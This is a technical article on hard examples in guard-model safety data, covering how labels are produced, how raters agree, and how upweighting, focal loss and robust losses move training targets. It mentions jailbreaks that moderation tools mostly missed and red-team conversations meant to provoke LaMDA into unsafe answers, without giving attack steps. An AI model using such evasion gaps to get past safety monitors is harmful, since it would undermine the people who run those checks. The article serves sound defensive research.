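# Hard examples in AI safety data: labelling error, genuine disagreement or real difficulty

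## Guard models, safety labels and why an example can be hard

A guard model is a classifier that labels the prompts people send to an AI system, or the answers the system gives, as safe or unsafe. Companies use guard models to block a request for bomb-making instructions before it reaches a chatbot, or an answer containing them before it reaches the user. Recent guard models are usually small language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text) that developers train further on examples with safety labels.

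Some of those examples are hard, meaning that the model keeps getting them wrong or switches between the two labels during training. Many developers respond by upweighting hard examples, which makes them count for more in training. Whether that is wise depends on why the example is hard. A wrong label, a real dispute among people, a gap in the written rules and a well-disguised attack can all produce the same pattern of failures, but they call for different treatment.

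A guard can let harmful content through, or it can block harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. A safe example that closely resembles an unsafe one is called a hard negative, and developers deliberately add many of them to training data.

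### Where the labels come from

Four datasets turn up again and again in this field, and their makers produced the labels in quite different ways.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 prompts that real users typed into a public chatbot. An automatic toxicity score cleared the prompts that looked plainly harmless, which reduced the labelling work by about 60%. Four researchers labelled the rest themselves and settled disagreements by discussion. They found about 7% of all the prompts toxic.

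In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 crowdworkers judged question-and-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm. The larger release has 333,963 labelled entries but only 99,734 distinct pairs, because each pair received 3.34 labels on average. The smaller release has one label per pair, so nobody can tell from it where a second person would have disagreed.

A standing team of 12 annotators labelled NVIDIA's Aegis dataset, giving every item at least three labels. The first version, described in *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), has about 26,000 conversations and an unusual extra label, "Needs Caution", for cases too ambiguous to call. A developer can count these cases as unsafe to get a defensive guard, or as safe to get a permissive one. The successor, described in *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), has 34,248 samples.

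WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, has about 92,000 examples, and language models wrote most of the training set. GPT-4 checked the generated answers against their intended labels. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human votes on 500 items and found 92% agreement for harmful prompts and 82% for harmful answers. Three people labelled each item in the test set.

Language models now do much of the labelling elsewhere too. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 samples from nine datasets, including the four above. They accepted a label only if models from three different companies agreed on it and on the categories of harm. The models agreed on 20,133 samples, and the other 12,327 (38%) went to human judges. Because models could agree that a text was unsafe and still differ over the category, the share on which they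 disagreed about safety itself must be smaller.

Most datasets reduce the annotators' votes on each item to a single label. Suppose three people rate a prompt and two choose "unsafe". The majority label is "unsafe", and a guard trained on it gets the same target as it would from a unanimous vote. A developer can instead train the guard on the share of "unsafe" votes, here two thirds, as a soft label. Rao and colleagues used majority labels for their test set and discarded items on which no two annotators agreed, which was possible because annotators could answer "unsure". So benchmarks for guards sometimes leave out the most doubtful cases.

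### Measuring agreement and measuring a guard

Raw agreement overstates how reliable raters are when one label is much more common than the other. For example, two raters might label the same 100 prompts and each call 20 of them unsafe. If both choose "unsafe" on 12 prompts and both choose "safe" on 72, they agree on 84%. If they had assigned their 20 "unsafe" labels at random, they would still agree on about 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement above chance the raters achieved: (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for complete agreement. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two raters. For the WildGuardMix test set, it was 0.55 on harmful prompts and 0.50 on harmful answers.

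Correcting for chance agreement changes how datasets compare. The ToxicChat researchers agreed on 96% of a trial batch, and the BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on 82% of their safety labels. But only 7% of the trial batch was toxic, while 55% of BeaverTails was unsafe, so chance alone would give about 87% agreement in the ToxicChat batch and 51% in BeaverTails. If both published percentages are averages over pairs of raters, the kappas are roughly 0.71 for ToxicChat and 0.63 for BeaverTails.

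The guard itself is usually scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its flags that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe prompts it catches). For example, a guard might flag 25 of the same 100 prompts, including 15 of the 20 whose final label is "unsafe". Its precision is then 15/25 = 0.60, its recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and its F1 is 0.67. The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. When Lin and colleagues tried OpenAI's moderation tool on ToxicChat, precision was 84.3% and recall was 11.7%, so F1 was 20.6%.

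Labelling errors also affect F1. Suppose five of the guard's ten false alarms were really unsafe prompts that an annotator had labelled safe. Correcting those labels would raise precision and recall to 20/25 each, and F1 from 0.67 to 0.80, without any change to the guard.

### Four reasons for one failure

A guard model in training might keep giving the wrong label to this prompt: "My grandfather has forgotten the code to the box where he keeps his pills. How can I open it without him noticing?" This could happen for several different reasons.

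Perhaps the annotator read only the first sentence, imagined a grandchild trying to help, and chose "safe". But the policy forbids help with secretly getting at another person's medicine. If that is what happened, the example is mislabelled, meaning that its own annotator, or any careful reader of the policy, would withdraw the recorded label on a second look. The guard model was right to answer "unsafe", and the label should be corrected.

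In another case, the policy asks whether a request is likely to lead to harm, and the raters have thought hard about it. One looks after a parent with dementia and knows that carers quietly move pills to prevent an overdose. Another has watched a relative steal painkillers. They listen to each other's reasons, and neither changes their mind. This is a contested example, one on which careful raters who understand the task still give different labels. Since there is no mistake to correct, the developer can keep the split in the training target, or somebody with the authority to do so can pick a side and take responsibility for the choice.

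The problem may instead be the policy. If it forbids theft and drug misuse but doesn't cover relatives who act for a person in their care, the example is underspecified and annotators have to guess. They may well all make the same guess, so an underspecified example can show perfect agreement, and collecting more votes would only make the guess look more reliable. The solution is to add a rule on carers, then relabel this prompt and others like it.

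Last, the rule may be explicit and every careful rater may label the prompt "unsafe", but only after reading its closing words, "without him noticing". Everything before them reads as kindness, so a classifier that relies on surface wording will tend to get the label wrong. The example is difficult because its label is hard to reach, even though careful raters agree on it. Here the guard is wrong and the label should stay, so it makes sense to train the guard more on such prompts. Advocates of upweighting usually have this case in mind.

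The prompt is identical in all of these histories. Only the policy and how the raters applied it differ, so neither the text nor the guard's error record is enough to identify why the example is hard.

Recent work sorts hard cases along similar lines, though no scheme quite covers them all. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open guard model, divides the model's benchmark failures into genuine errors, mislabels, and controversial cases that the developers' written policy leaves unresolved. It has no separate category for disputes that would persist under a clearer policy. *GLiGuard* (2026), on another guard model, distinguishes only genuine model errors and annotation artefacts. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) classify disagreement between raters by its cause. Some annotators misunderstand the task, which calls for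 better training and quality control. Some disagreement comes from loose policy wording, which the policy's owner can tighten. The rest reflects different views of what harm is, and for this they propose deliberation about whose views to include. A majority vote does not distinguish these three causes. Their scheme covers only disagreement, so it leaves out difficult examples that every rater gets right.

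They also concede that an unclear policy is hard to distinguish from a clash of values, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. In the pill box example, a new rule on carers would settle the label by adopting one of the two raters' judgements.

### Hard for a model, disputed among people

Guard failures and human disagreement sometimes occur on the same examples, but either can happen without the other, so a guard's failure alone doesn't show that people would disagree.

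Moderation models can miss jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, even when people can agree on how to label them. In ToxicChat, the researchers reached a common label for each jailbreak, but OpenAI's moderation tool caught only about 1 in 10 of them and Google's Perspective tool about 1 in 80.

The reverse case is harder to see because a majority label hides the minority view. Oesterling and colleagues predicted the recorded labels of BeaverTails answers on drugs and weapons with about 90% accuracy, using little more than a weighted checklist of topics in each text. Two BeaverTails crowdworkers agree about 82% of the time. The figures cover different parts of the data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a very simple model can easily learn labels that a fair number of people would reject.

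One current guard model uses a label that does not separate disagreement from difficulty. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, adds a "controversial" class for content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement across applications. Rather than asking people to identify such content, the team trained some models to be strict and others to be lenient by changing the mix of safe and unsafe training examples. They then marked an example "controversial" where the models' predictions conflicted. This procedure finds examples near the models' decision boundary. Some will be contested or underspecified, but the procedure could just as easily pick out difficult examples with clear answers.

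Users can count the "controversial" class as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). For the largest Qwen3Guard model, switching from strict to loose raises F1 on ToxicChat from 68.9 to 82.8 but lowers it on the first Aegis dataset from 91.4 to 76.0. The model is the same in both modes, but the two benchmarks have different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. An answer that is clearly wrong under one dataset's policy may therefore be correct under the other's.

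### Two aims of labelling

The meaning of disagreement between raters depends on what they were asked to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply one written standard and set aside their own opinions, from descriptive labelling, in which they record those opinions, as in a survey.

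In an experiment to show the contrast, three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and their average agreement was 74%, with a kappa of 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and their agreement was 94%, with a kappa of 0.78. The control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition, and their kappa was 0.15. This suggests that asking annotators to apply a standard does little to improve agreement unless they have detailed guidelines.

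Under the prescriptive aim, disagreement is a fault. Either a rater misapplied the guidelines and the example is mislabelled, or the guidelines were inadequate and the example is underspecified. Under the descriptive aim, disagreement may be what the survey set out to find, or it may be carelessness. The two are hard to separate because there is no official answer to check against.

A guard model that enforces a company's policy needs prescriptive labels. Most safety datasets look prescriptive, but in practice they mix applying a policy with surveying annotators' own reactions. The annotation instructions for the first Aegis dataset include a detailed policy but also tell annotators to watch for cues such as "does the text make you feel uncomfortable". Two annotators who follow the instructions faithfully can answer this differently, and a developer who then counts the minority vote as an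 error is marking someone's feelings as wrong. Even good guidelines leave some disagreement of this kind, as Röttger and colleagues accept, because no set of rules anticipates every case.

### Perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that dataset makers should keep differing annotations because they carry information. Aroyo and Welty made an early case for it in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed. The workers all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses "treats", but they split over a sentence about wartime doctors who, short of antibiotics, used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Aroyo and Welty argued that the split measures how unclear the sentence is, and that a single label would discard that measurement. They acknowledged that disagreement can also expose a careless worker,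 and they scored workers accordingly.

Aroyo and Welty argue that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without raising quality. By that reasoning, the 0.78 in the hate-speech experiment makes the labels look somewhat better than they are. The objection is strong when raters are judging what a sentence means, since guidelines cannot change the meaning. It is weaker for a guard model, because a safety policy is a decision about what to block, and guidelines that spell out the decision help to create the right answer. But the objection is strong again when a rule forces raters to give definite answers on cases its writers never considered.

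*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) named the position "data perspectivism". Its weak form collects many labels and then reduces them to one, while the strong form keeps them all through training and evaluation. But low agreement can also come from difficulty, and in such cases the majority may be wrong. In one of the paper's own examples, doctors who grade slides of ovarian cancer reach a kappa of only 0.25, though presumably few of them would call a tumour's grade a matter of perspective.

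In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are each plausible, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that only one side can be right, and considered telling errors from hard cases in practice an important and largely overlooked problem. In *Position*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) go further and treat preserving variation as an end in itself, whether or not it improves a model. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025 and describe a "consensus trap" in which dataset makers still treat disagreement as technical noise.

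Annotators' disagreement can be preserved only up to a point in a guard model, because the model must either block a message or let it pass. Xu and colleagues discuss the same problem in courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissents beside it. Similarly, a dataset can include each annotator's label along with the majority label, so that later developers can at least see which of a guard's hard examples the annotators disagreed on.

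## Theory: what extra weight does to a wrong, contested or difficult label

A guard model gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, which developers can treat as the probability that the prompt is unsafe. The guard blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5. During training, the labels push each score towards a target. Extra weight on hard examples may help the guard reach that target, or it may move the target, which a developer can easily do by accident.

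### The target for a single prompt

Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen qualified rater calls a prompt unsafe, and let q be the guard's score for it. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes labels as draws from a probability distribution, in contrast to the usual assumption that each example has one true class. A difficult prompt has a p close to 0 or 1, but q favours the wrong label. A mislabelled prompt also has a p close to 0 or 1, but the recorded label is the one raters are unlikely to choose. A contested prompt has an intermediate p. An underspecified prompt can have any p, and a new rule in the policy could change it.

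Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy loss, which penalises a score of q by −log q for each "unsafe" vote and −log(1 − q) for each "safe" vote. If a share p of raters vote "unsafe", the average penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. Each "unsafe" vote pushes the score up with a force of 1 − q, and each "safe" vote pushes it down with a force of q. If six of ten raters vote "unsafe" and four vote "safe", the forces balance when 6(1 − q) = 4q, so the target score is 0.6.

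If the developer replaces the ten votes with the majority label, the "safe" votes no longer lower the score, and the target becomes 1. But guards also learn from groups of similar prompts, and small panels of raters will not always produce the same majority across such a group. With p = 0.6, the majority votes "unsafe" 65% of the time in a panel of three, 75% in a panel of 11, and 85% in a panel of 25. Larger panels therefore make the guard more confident, even though four raters in ten still disagree with the majority.

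*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves a version of this for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Training on every vote recovers the true p. Training on majority labels roughly recovers the chance that a majority is right, and the gap between the two widens as panels grow. The paper also finds an advantage for majority labels when the classifier relies on a wrong assumption about how raters vote. In that case, adding raters keeps improving the classifier's verdicts if it learns from majority labels, but hardly helps if it learns from individual votes. In the paper's model, all raters share one standard and depart from it at random, which fits careless raters better than raters with different values.

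### Weights that leave the target alone

If a developer doubles the weight of all ten votes on the prompt, both forces double and still balance at 0.6. The same holds for any weight that depends only on the example and not on its label, because multiplying the average penalty by a positive number does not move its minimum.

Weights based on a prompt's length or language are of this kind, and so are weights based on how close the guard's score is to 0.5, since they don't depend on which label the annotator recorded. A developer can therefore give extra weight to examples the guard is unsure about without changing their targets. Active learning selects examples in a similar way, by having people label those the model is least sure about. But as Gruber and colleagues point out, it often assumes that each example has one true label and that the annotator always supplies it. If the guard is unsure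 because raters are split, collecting more labels will only confirm the split.

Weights of this kind still affect a guard that can't fit every example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, compare this to fitting a straight line to data from a curve. The line has to miss some points, and the weights determine which ones. Similarly, a small guard that relies on surface wording may be unable to catch disguised requests without also blocking some innocent ones. Extra weight on the disguised requests then shifts its errors towards over-refusal. Weights also matter when data are scarce, because the guard depends more on how a few heavily weighted examples happened to be labelled.

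Large networks can often fit every label in their training data, and then how heavily each example is weighted may matter little. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. They saw the same pattern when fine-tuning BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a mathematical account of the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase in which weights have an effect.

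Developers often fine-tune guard models for only a few passes over the data, so example weights probably still matter. Training for longer would be a poor way to cancel out a bad weighting, because a network that fits every label also fits the wrong ones.

### Weights that move the target

Most hard-example mining uses the label, since it selects examples on which the guard's answer differs from the label. For instance, the training of GuardReasoner, an open guard model, gives more weight to an example the more often the model's answers contradict the label.

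For the earlier prompt with six "unsafe" votes and four "safe" votes, a guard that has reached the right target of 0.6 gives the verdict "unsafe", which contradicts the four "safe" votes. If the developer doubles the weight of those four votes, they count as eight. The forces then balance when 6(1 − q) = 8q, which gives a target of 6/14, or about 0.43. The verdict changes to "safe" even though the votes are the same.

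More generally, if each vote against the guard's verdict counts k times, the verdict flips once k exceeds the ratio of majority to minority votes. Here that ratio is 1.5, so doubling the weight of those votes is enough to flip it. If 95 of 100 raters had chosen "unsafe", the ratio would be 19, and doubling would only lower the target from 0.95 to 0.90.

If the developer keeps updating the weights, the guard does not settle on "safe" either. Once its score drops below 0.5, the guard contradicts the six "unsafe" votes, and doubling their weight raises the target to 12/16 = 0.75. The score then rises past 0.5 and comes back down. With doubled weights, this happens to every prompt on which the majority has less than two thirds of the vote. The guard's score ends up near 0.5 for all of them, whether the vote was 51 to 49 or 65 to 35.

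Many datasets have only one label per prompt, but the same arithmetic applies to groups of similar prompts. If 60 of 100 near-identical prompts are labelled "unsafe" and 40 are labelled "safe", doubling the weight of the 40 has the same effect as doubling the weight of four "safe" votes against six "unsafe" votes on a single prompt.

Extra weight works much better on difficult examples. If careful raters label 98 of 100 variants of the request to open a grandfather's pill box "without him noticing" as "unsafe", and the guard labels them all "safe", the 98 correct labels get the extra weight. The target barely moves, from 0.98 to 0.99, and the extra weight pushes the guard harder towards it.

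The effect of extra weight on mislabelled examples depends on whether the errors are scattered or concentrated. Five scattered errors among 100 similar prompts do little harm at double weight, as the 95-to-5 case shows. But if annotators mislabel most prompts of one kind in the same way, extra weight makes a guard that initially judged those prompts correctly learn the error faster.

Selecting examples by surprise need not distort the result if the developer corrects for it. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) describes a way to shrink huge datasets in which most examples are obvious, as in spam filtering. The method first fits a rough "pilot" model, then keeps each example with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it. Suppose the pilot gives a score of 0.9 to 100 similar emails, of which 90 are spam. The method keeps each spam email with probability 0.1 and each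 legitimate one with probability 0.9. On average nine of each remain, so the proportion of spam among these emails falls from 90% to about half.

Fithian and Hastie then add the pilot's log-odds, log(0.9/0.1) in this example, back to the new model's output. They proved that this recovers the original probabilities if the pilot is accurate and the model has the right form, though with twice the variance of training on all the data. Ordinary hard-example mining selects examples in a similar way but omits this correction.

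### How mining concentrates wrong labels

Mining also changes the mix of examples that the guard learns from. In an invented dataset of 1,000 examples, 50 (5%) have wrong labels. The guard's predictions differ from 90% of the wrong labels (45) and 10% of the right ones (95). Mining these disagreements gives a set of 140 examples, 32% of which are mislabelled.

Let e be the share of wrong labels in the dataset, a the fraction of wrong labels the guard contradicts, and b the fraction of right labels it contradicts. The mislabelled share of the mined set is ea / (ea + (1 − e)b). The table below keeps a at 90% and varies e and b. All inputs are illustrative.

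| Wrong labels in the dataset | Mislabelled share if the guard contradicts 30% of right labels | If it contradicts 10% | If it contradicts 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 31% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 70% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 92% |

As a guard model improves, the examples mined from its disagreements with the labels become less useful for training. A weak guard contradicts many labels because it is wrong, so most of the examples it finds are worth learning. As it makes fewer mistakes, the label is more likely to be wrong when the two disagree.

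However, the share of errors in the mined set can also be low because the guard has memorised wrong labels. If the guard in the first example contradicted only 30% of the wrong labels because it had memorised the rest, the mislabelled share would fall from 32% to 14%.

Contested examples add to the problem. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 on another 100 of the 1,000 examples, and each of these has a label from one randomly chosen rater. Even if the guard always predicts the majority label, its output will differ from about 40 of these labels. The mined set then contains 45 mislabelled examples, 40 contested ones and 85 with clear and correct labels. Only those 85, half of the set, are the difficult examples the developer was looking for.

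### Methods that favour hard examples

The best-known methods for favouring hard examples come from settings where easy examples far outnumber hard ones. Object detectors, which find things such as cars in images, may process 100,000 patches of background for every object. In the mid-1990s, face detection researchers began adding their detectors' false alarms to the training data, a technique later called hard negative mining.

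Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, selected hard examples continuously during training. At each step, their detector computes the loss on about 4,000 image regions, removes near-duplicates and learns only from the 128 with the highest loss. In one test, this raised mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, by 2.4 points over the usual sampling rules. The labels come from boxes that people draw around objects. If an annotator missed an object, its region would be labelled as background and have a very high loss, so the method would tend to select it.

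AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm from 1997, trains a series of simple classifiers and combines them in a weighted vote. After each round, it raises the weight of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong. If each classifier has a weighted error rate of 20%, each miss quadruples an example's weight relative to an example classified correctly. After five rounds, an example that every classifier got wrong weighs 1,024 times as much as one that every classifier got right. The extra weight is useful for a difficult example, but a mislabelled one can gain weight in the same way.

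Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept all the examples but shrank the loss on easy ones. If s is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, the focal loss is

FL = −(1 − s)^γ log s.

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. Lin, Goyal and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2, which makes the loss 100 times smaller at s = 0.9 but at most four times smaller when s is 0.5 or below. So the examples the model gets wrong dominate training. They noted that robust losses do the opposite, reducing the influence of examples with large errors.

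### Focal loss and calibrated scores

The extra factor in focal loss depends on the recorded label, so it moves the target. In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) worked out how the target moves and proved that the class with the highest true probability still gets the highest score. With a threshold of 0.5, focal loss therefore does not flip the verdict as doubling did. At a score of exactly 0.5, it gives votes on both sides the same weight, so the majority pushes the score to its own side. Under the doubling rule, the weights jump at that point.

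The score itself is no longer a true probability. With two classes, it is always too close to 0.5, except where p is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1. Under the paper's formula with γ = 2, a prompt that 60% of raters call unsafe gets a target score of about 0.54, and one that 90% call unsafe gets about 0.69. A developer who blocks only prompts that score above 0.7 would let the second one through.

After training, a developer can invert the same formula to recover p from the score without changing any verdict. This works only if the model has reached the minimum of the focal loss, and real networks often don't reach it.

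In practice, focal loss sometimes improves calibration, so that scores match observed frequencies more closely. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues suggest that two errors cancel out. Large networks trained on single labels tend to be overconfident, and focal loss makes them less confident. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best γ was 0 for their smallest network and 2 for their largest. On 30 other datasets, plain cross-entropy was usually better unless they applied the correction. Focal loss lowers confidence on clear and contested examples alike, so better average calibration does not mean that the guard has learned which prompts people disagree about.

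### Methods that distrust hard examples

Researchers who work on noisy labels suspect that an example with a high loss probably has a wrong label. Small-loss selection trains a network briefly on all the data, then continues with only the examples that have a low loss. *Co-teaching* (2018) uses two networks, and each picks low-loss examples for the other to learn from. It relies on the tendency of deep networks to learn clean, easy patterns before they memorise errors.

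Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, proved that low loss can identify correctly labelled examples under certain conditions. They assume that every example has one true class and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on that class. They also assume that the true class is the most likely label for each example, and that each label is most likely on examples that truly belong to that class. Under these assumptions, an ideal network has a lower loss on every correct example than on any wrong one with the same recorded label.

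Suppose annotators flip 10% of the labels in each class. The ideal network learns this error rate and gives a probability of 0.9 to every right label and 0.1 to every wrong one. The losses are 0.11 and 2.30, so the two groups are easy to separate. But the theory assumes that no examples are difficult, so all correctly labelled examples of a class have the same loss. A real guard model may have a loss of 2.30 on a disguised attack that is correctly labelled, and a filter based on loss would discard it.

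Filters can also discard too much of one class. If annotators miss 30% of unsafe prompts but wrongly flag only 2% of safe ones, correct "unsafe" labels have a loss of 0.36 and correct "safe" labels have a loss of 0.02. A single cut-off at 0.3 would then remove every correct "unsafe" label. Gui and colleagues therefore recommend ranking examples separately within each class, and averaging each example's loss over training because it fluctuates.

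Noise-robust losses keep every example but limit the influence of those whose labels the model assigns very low probability. Mean absolute error is one such loss, and for a single label it is proportional to 1 − s. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) shows that many losses differ only in the weight they implicitly give each example. Cross-entropy gives a weight of 1 − s, so it already favours hard examples to some extent. Mean absolute error gives s(1 − s), which is highest for examples of medium difficulty. The weights for focal loss in this table follow from the same calculation.

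| Probability the model gives to the recorded label (s) | Weight under cross-entropy | Weight under focal loss (γ = 2) | Weight under mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.09 |

An example with s = 0.10 has 9 times the weight of one with s = 0.90 under cross-entropy, about 380 times under focal loss, and the same weight under mean absolute error. An example with s = 0.01, whose label the model considers very unlikely, has almost no influence under mean absolute error. That is ideal if the label is wrong, but the model can also hardly learn from a difficult example that it confidently misjudges.

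Giving hard examples less weight can lower accuracy even when the labels are clean. In Ou and Zhang's tests on CIFAR-100, training with mean absolute error led to about 10% accuracy, compared with 71% for cross-entropy. With 100 classes, the model initially gives each class a tiny probability, so almost every example starts with a tiny weight. The two losses did about equally well with ten classes, so a guard that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" should be less prone to this problem.

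Robust losses also discard the vote share. Under mean absolute error, votes on both sides have the same weight, q(1 − q), so six votes outweigh four at every score and the target is 1, as it would be for a vote of 51 to 49. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves the general result for symmetric losses, the family that includes mean absolute error. A model that minimises one of these losses learns whether p is above 0.5, but nobody can recover p from its output. Most familiar losses that preserve p are convex (bowl-shaped), and the paper cites an earlier result that convex losses are not robust even to purely random label flips. AdaBoost has the same weakness because it minimises a convex loss.

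### What each approach assumes about label noise

There are three main models of label noise. Under random noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Under class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the true class, as when annotators mislabel unsafe prompts more often than safe ones. Under example-dependent noise, the chance can vary from one prompt to the next. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) treats class-dependent noise as a very special case of example-dependent noise.

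Label noise in guard data is surely example-dependent, because annotators are more likely to misread a disguised request than a blunt one. But Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that methods for handling noise often assume random or class-dependent label flips, partly because researchers know little about how annotators come to make mistakes. They trace errors to the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies and passing circumstances such as tiredness. Item difficulty complicates small-loss selection, because if wrong labels are most common on difficult examples, a high loss may mean that the label is wrong, the prompt is difficult, or both.

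Hard-example mining usually has no explicit theory of label noise. It makes sense if nearly all the labels are correct, because a high loss then shows what the model has yet to learn. Small-loss selection assumes that enough labels are wrong that a high loss suggests a labelling error. Either can be reasonable, depending on the dataset and how good the guard model already is.

Contested examples violate both assumptions because they have no single true label, so the recorded label is neither right nor wrong. On the prompt with a six-to-four vote, a perfectly calibrated guard scores 0.6. Its loss is 0.51 on each "unsafe" vote and 0.92 on each "safe" vote. Mining doubles the weight of the "safe" votes, which moves the target to 0.43. A small-loss filter removes those votes, which moves the target to 1. Training towards either target makes the guard's calibration worse.

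Further training will not bring the loss on such a prompt close to zero either. The guard's average loss on the ten votes is 0.67 even when its score is exactly right, only slightly below the 0.69 it would get by scoring every prompt 0.5. So a developer who selects prompts for high loss will keep finding contested ones long after the guard has learned to classify the difficult ones.

Votes on a contested prompt can always be described as noise around a true label, but they don't establish that one exists. If 60% of raters call a prompt unsafe, the votes fit equally well whether the prompt is truly unsafe and raters err 40% of the time, is truly safe and they err 60% of the time, or has no true label and they simply disagree. Chew and colleagues offer a second version of their model for the last case, in which each annotator can have their own true label.

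Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, noted that methods for noisy labels give more weight to examples with low loss, while hard-example mining gives more to those with high loss. They argued that the choice between the two is ill-defined without an unbiased test set. They therefore collect a small set of examples with clean labels and use it to determine the weights. At each training step, an example gets weight only if learning from it would also reduce the loss on the clean set. This roughly triples the training time, but it gives the developer evidence beyond the example's own loss for telling a mislabelled example from a difficult one. On contested prompts, the clean set can only contain the judgements of whoever labelled it, so the weights will favour examples that agree with those judgements.

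## Studies with many raters per example

The calculations above treat p, the share of qualified raters who would call a prompt unsafe, as known. Developers rarely know p, because most safety datasets have only a few labels per example. HateXplain, a widely used hate-speech dataset, has three per example. A few research groups have paid for dozens or more labels per example, which is enough to estimate p and to see who disagrees with whom.

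### DICES

The best-known of these datasets is DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues presented in *DICES Dataset* (2023). Its conversations come from a corpus of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, a Google chatbot, into unsafe answers. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judged only the chatbot's last reply.

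The dataset has two parts. For DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India labelled 990 conversations. Each rater saw only some of them, so each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings. For DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each labelled all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters from 12 groups, formed by crossing three generations with four racial or ethnic groups. They later excluded 19 of the 123 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, leaving 104 for their analysis.

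Raters answered 16 safety questions in DICES-350 and 24 in DICES-990. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and policy violations such as promoting a brand. Raters could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". In DICES-350, just over 60% of overall verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

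One "yes" is enough to mark a conversation unsafe, so even a rater who rarely makes mistakes will mislabel many harmless conversations. A rater who clicks "yes" by mistake on 2% of questions has a 1 − 0.98^16 chance of at least one such mistake in 16 questions, and would therefore call about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

Each conversation in DICES-350 also has a label from a trust and safety expert, which a pool of five experts then verified. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, while the reverse happened on only 4%. This imbalance suggests that the experts had a lower threshold for "unsafe", or noticed harms that most of the crowd missed. More raters would not have closed the gap, since they would only have made the estimate of the crowd's opinion more precise.

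The raters also disagreed a great deal with each other. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 for their agreement. Like kappa, this measure corrects for chance. The paper also finds that demographics predict DICES ratings only weakly.

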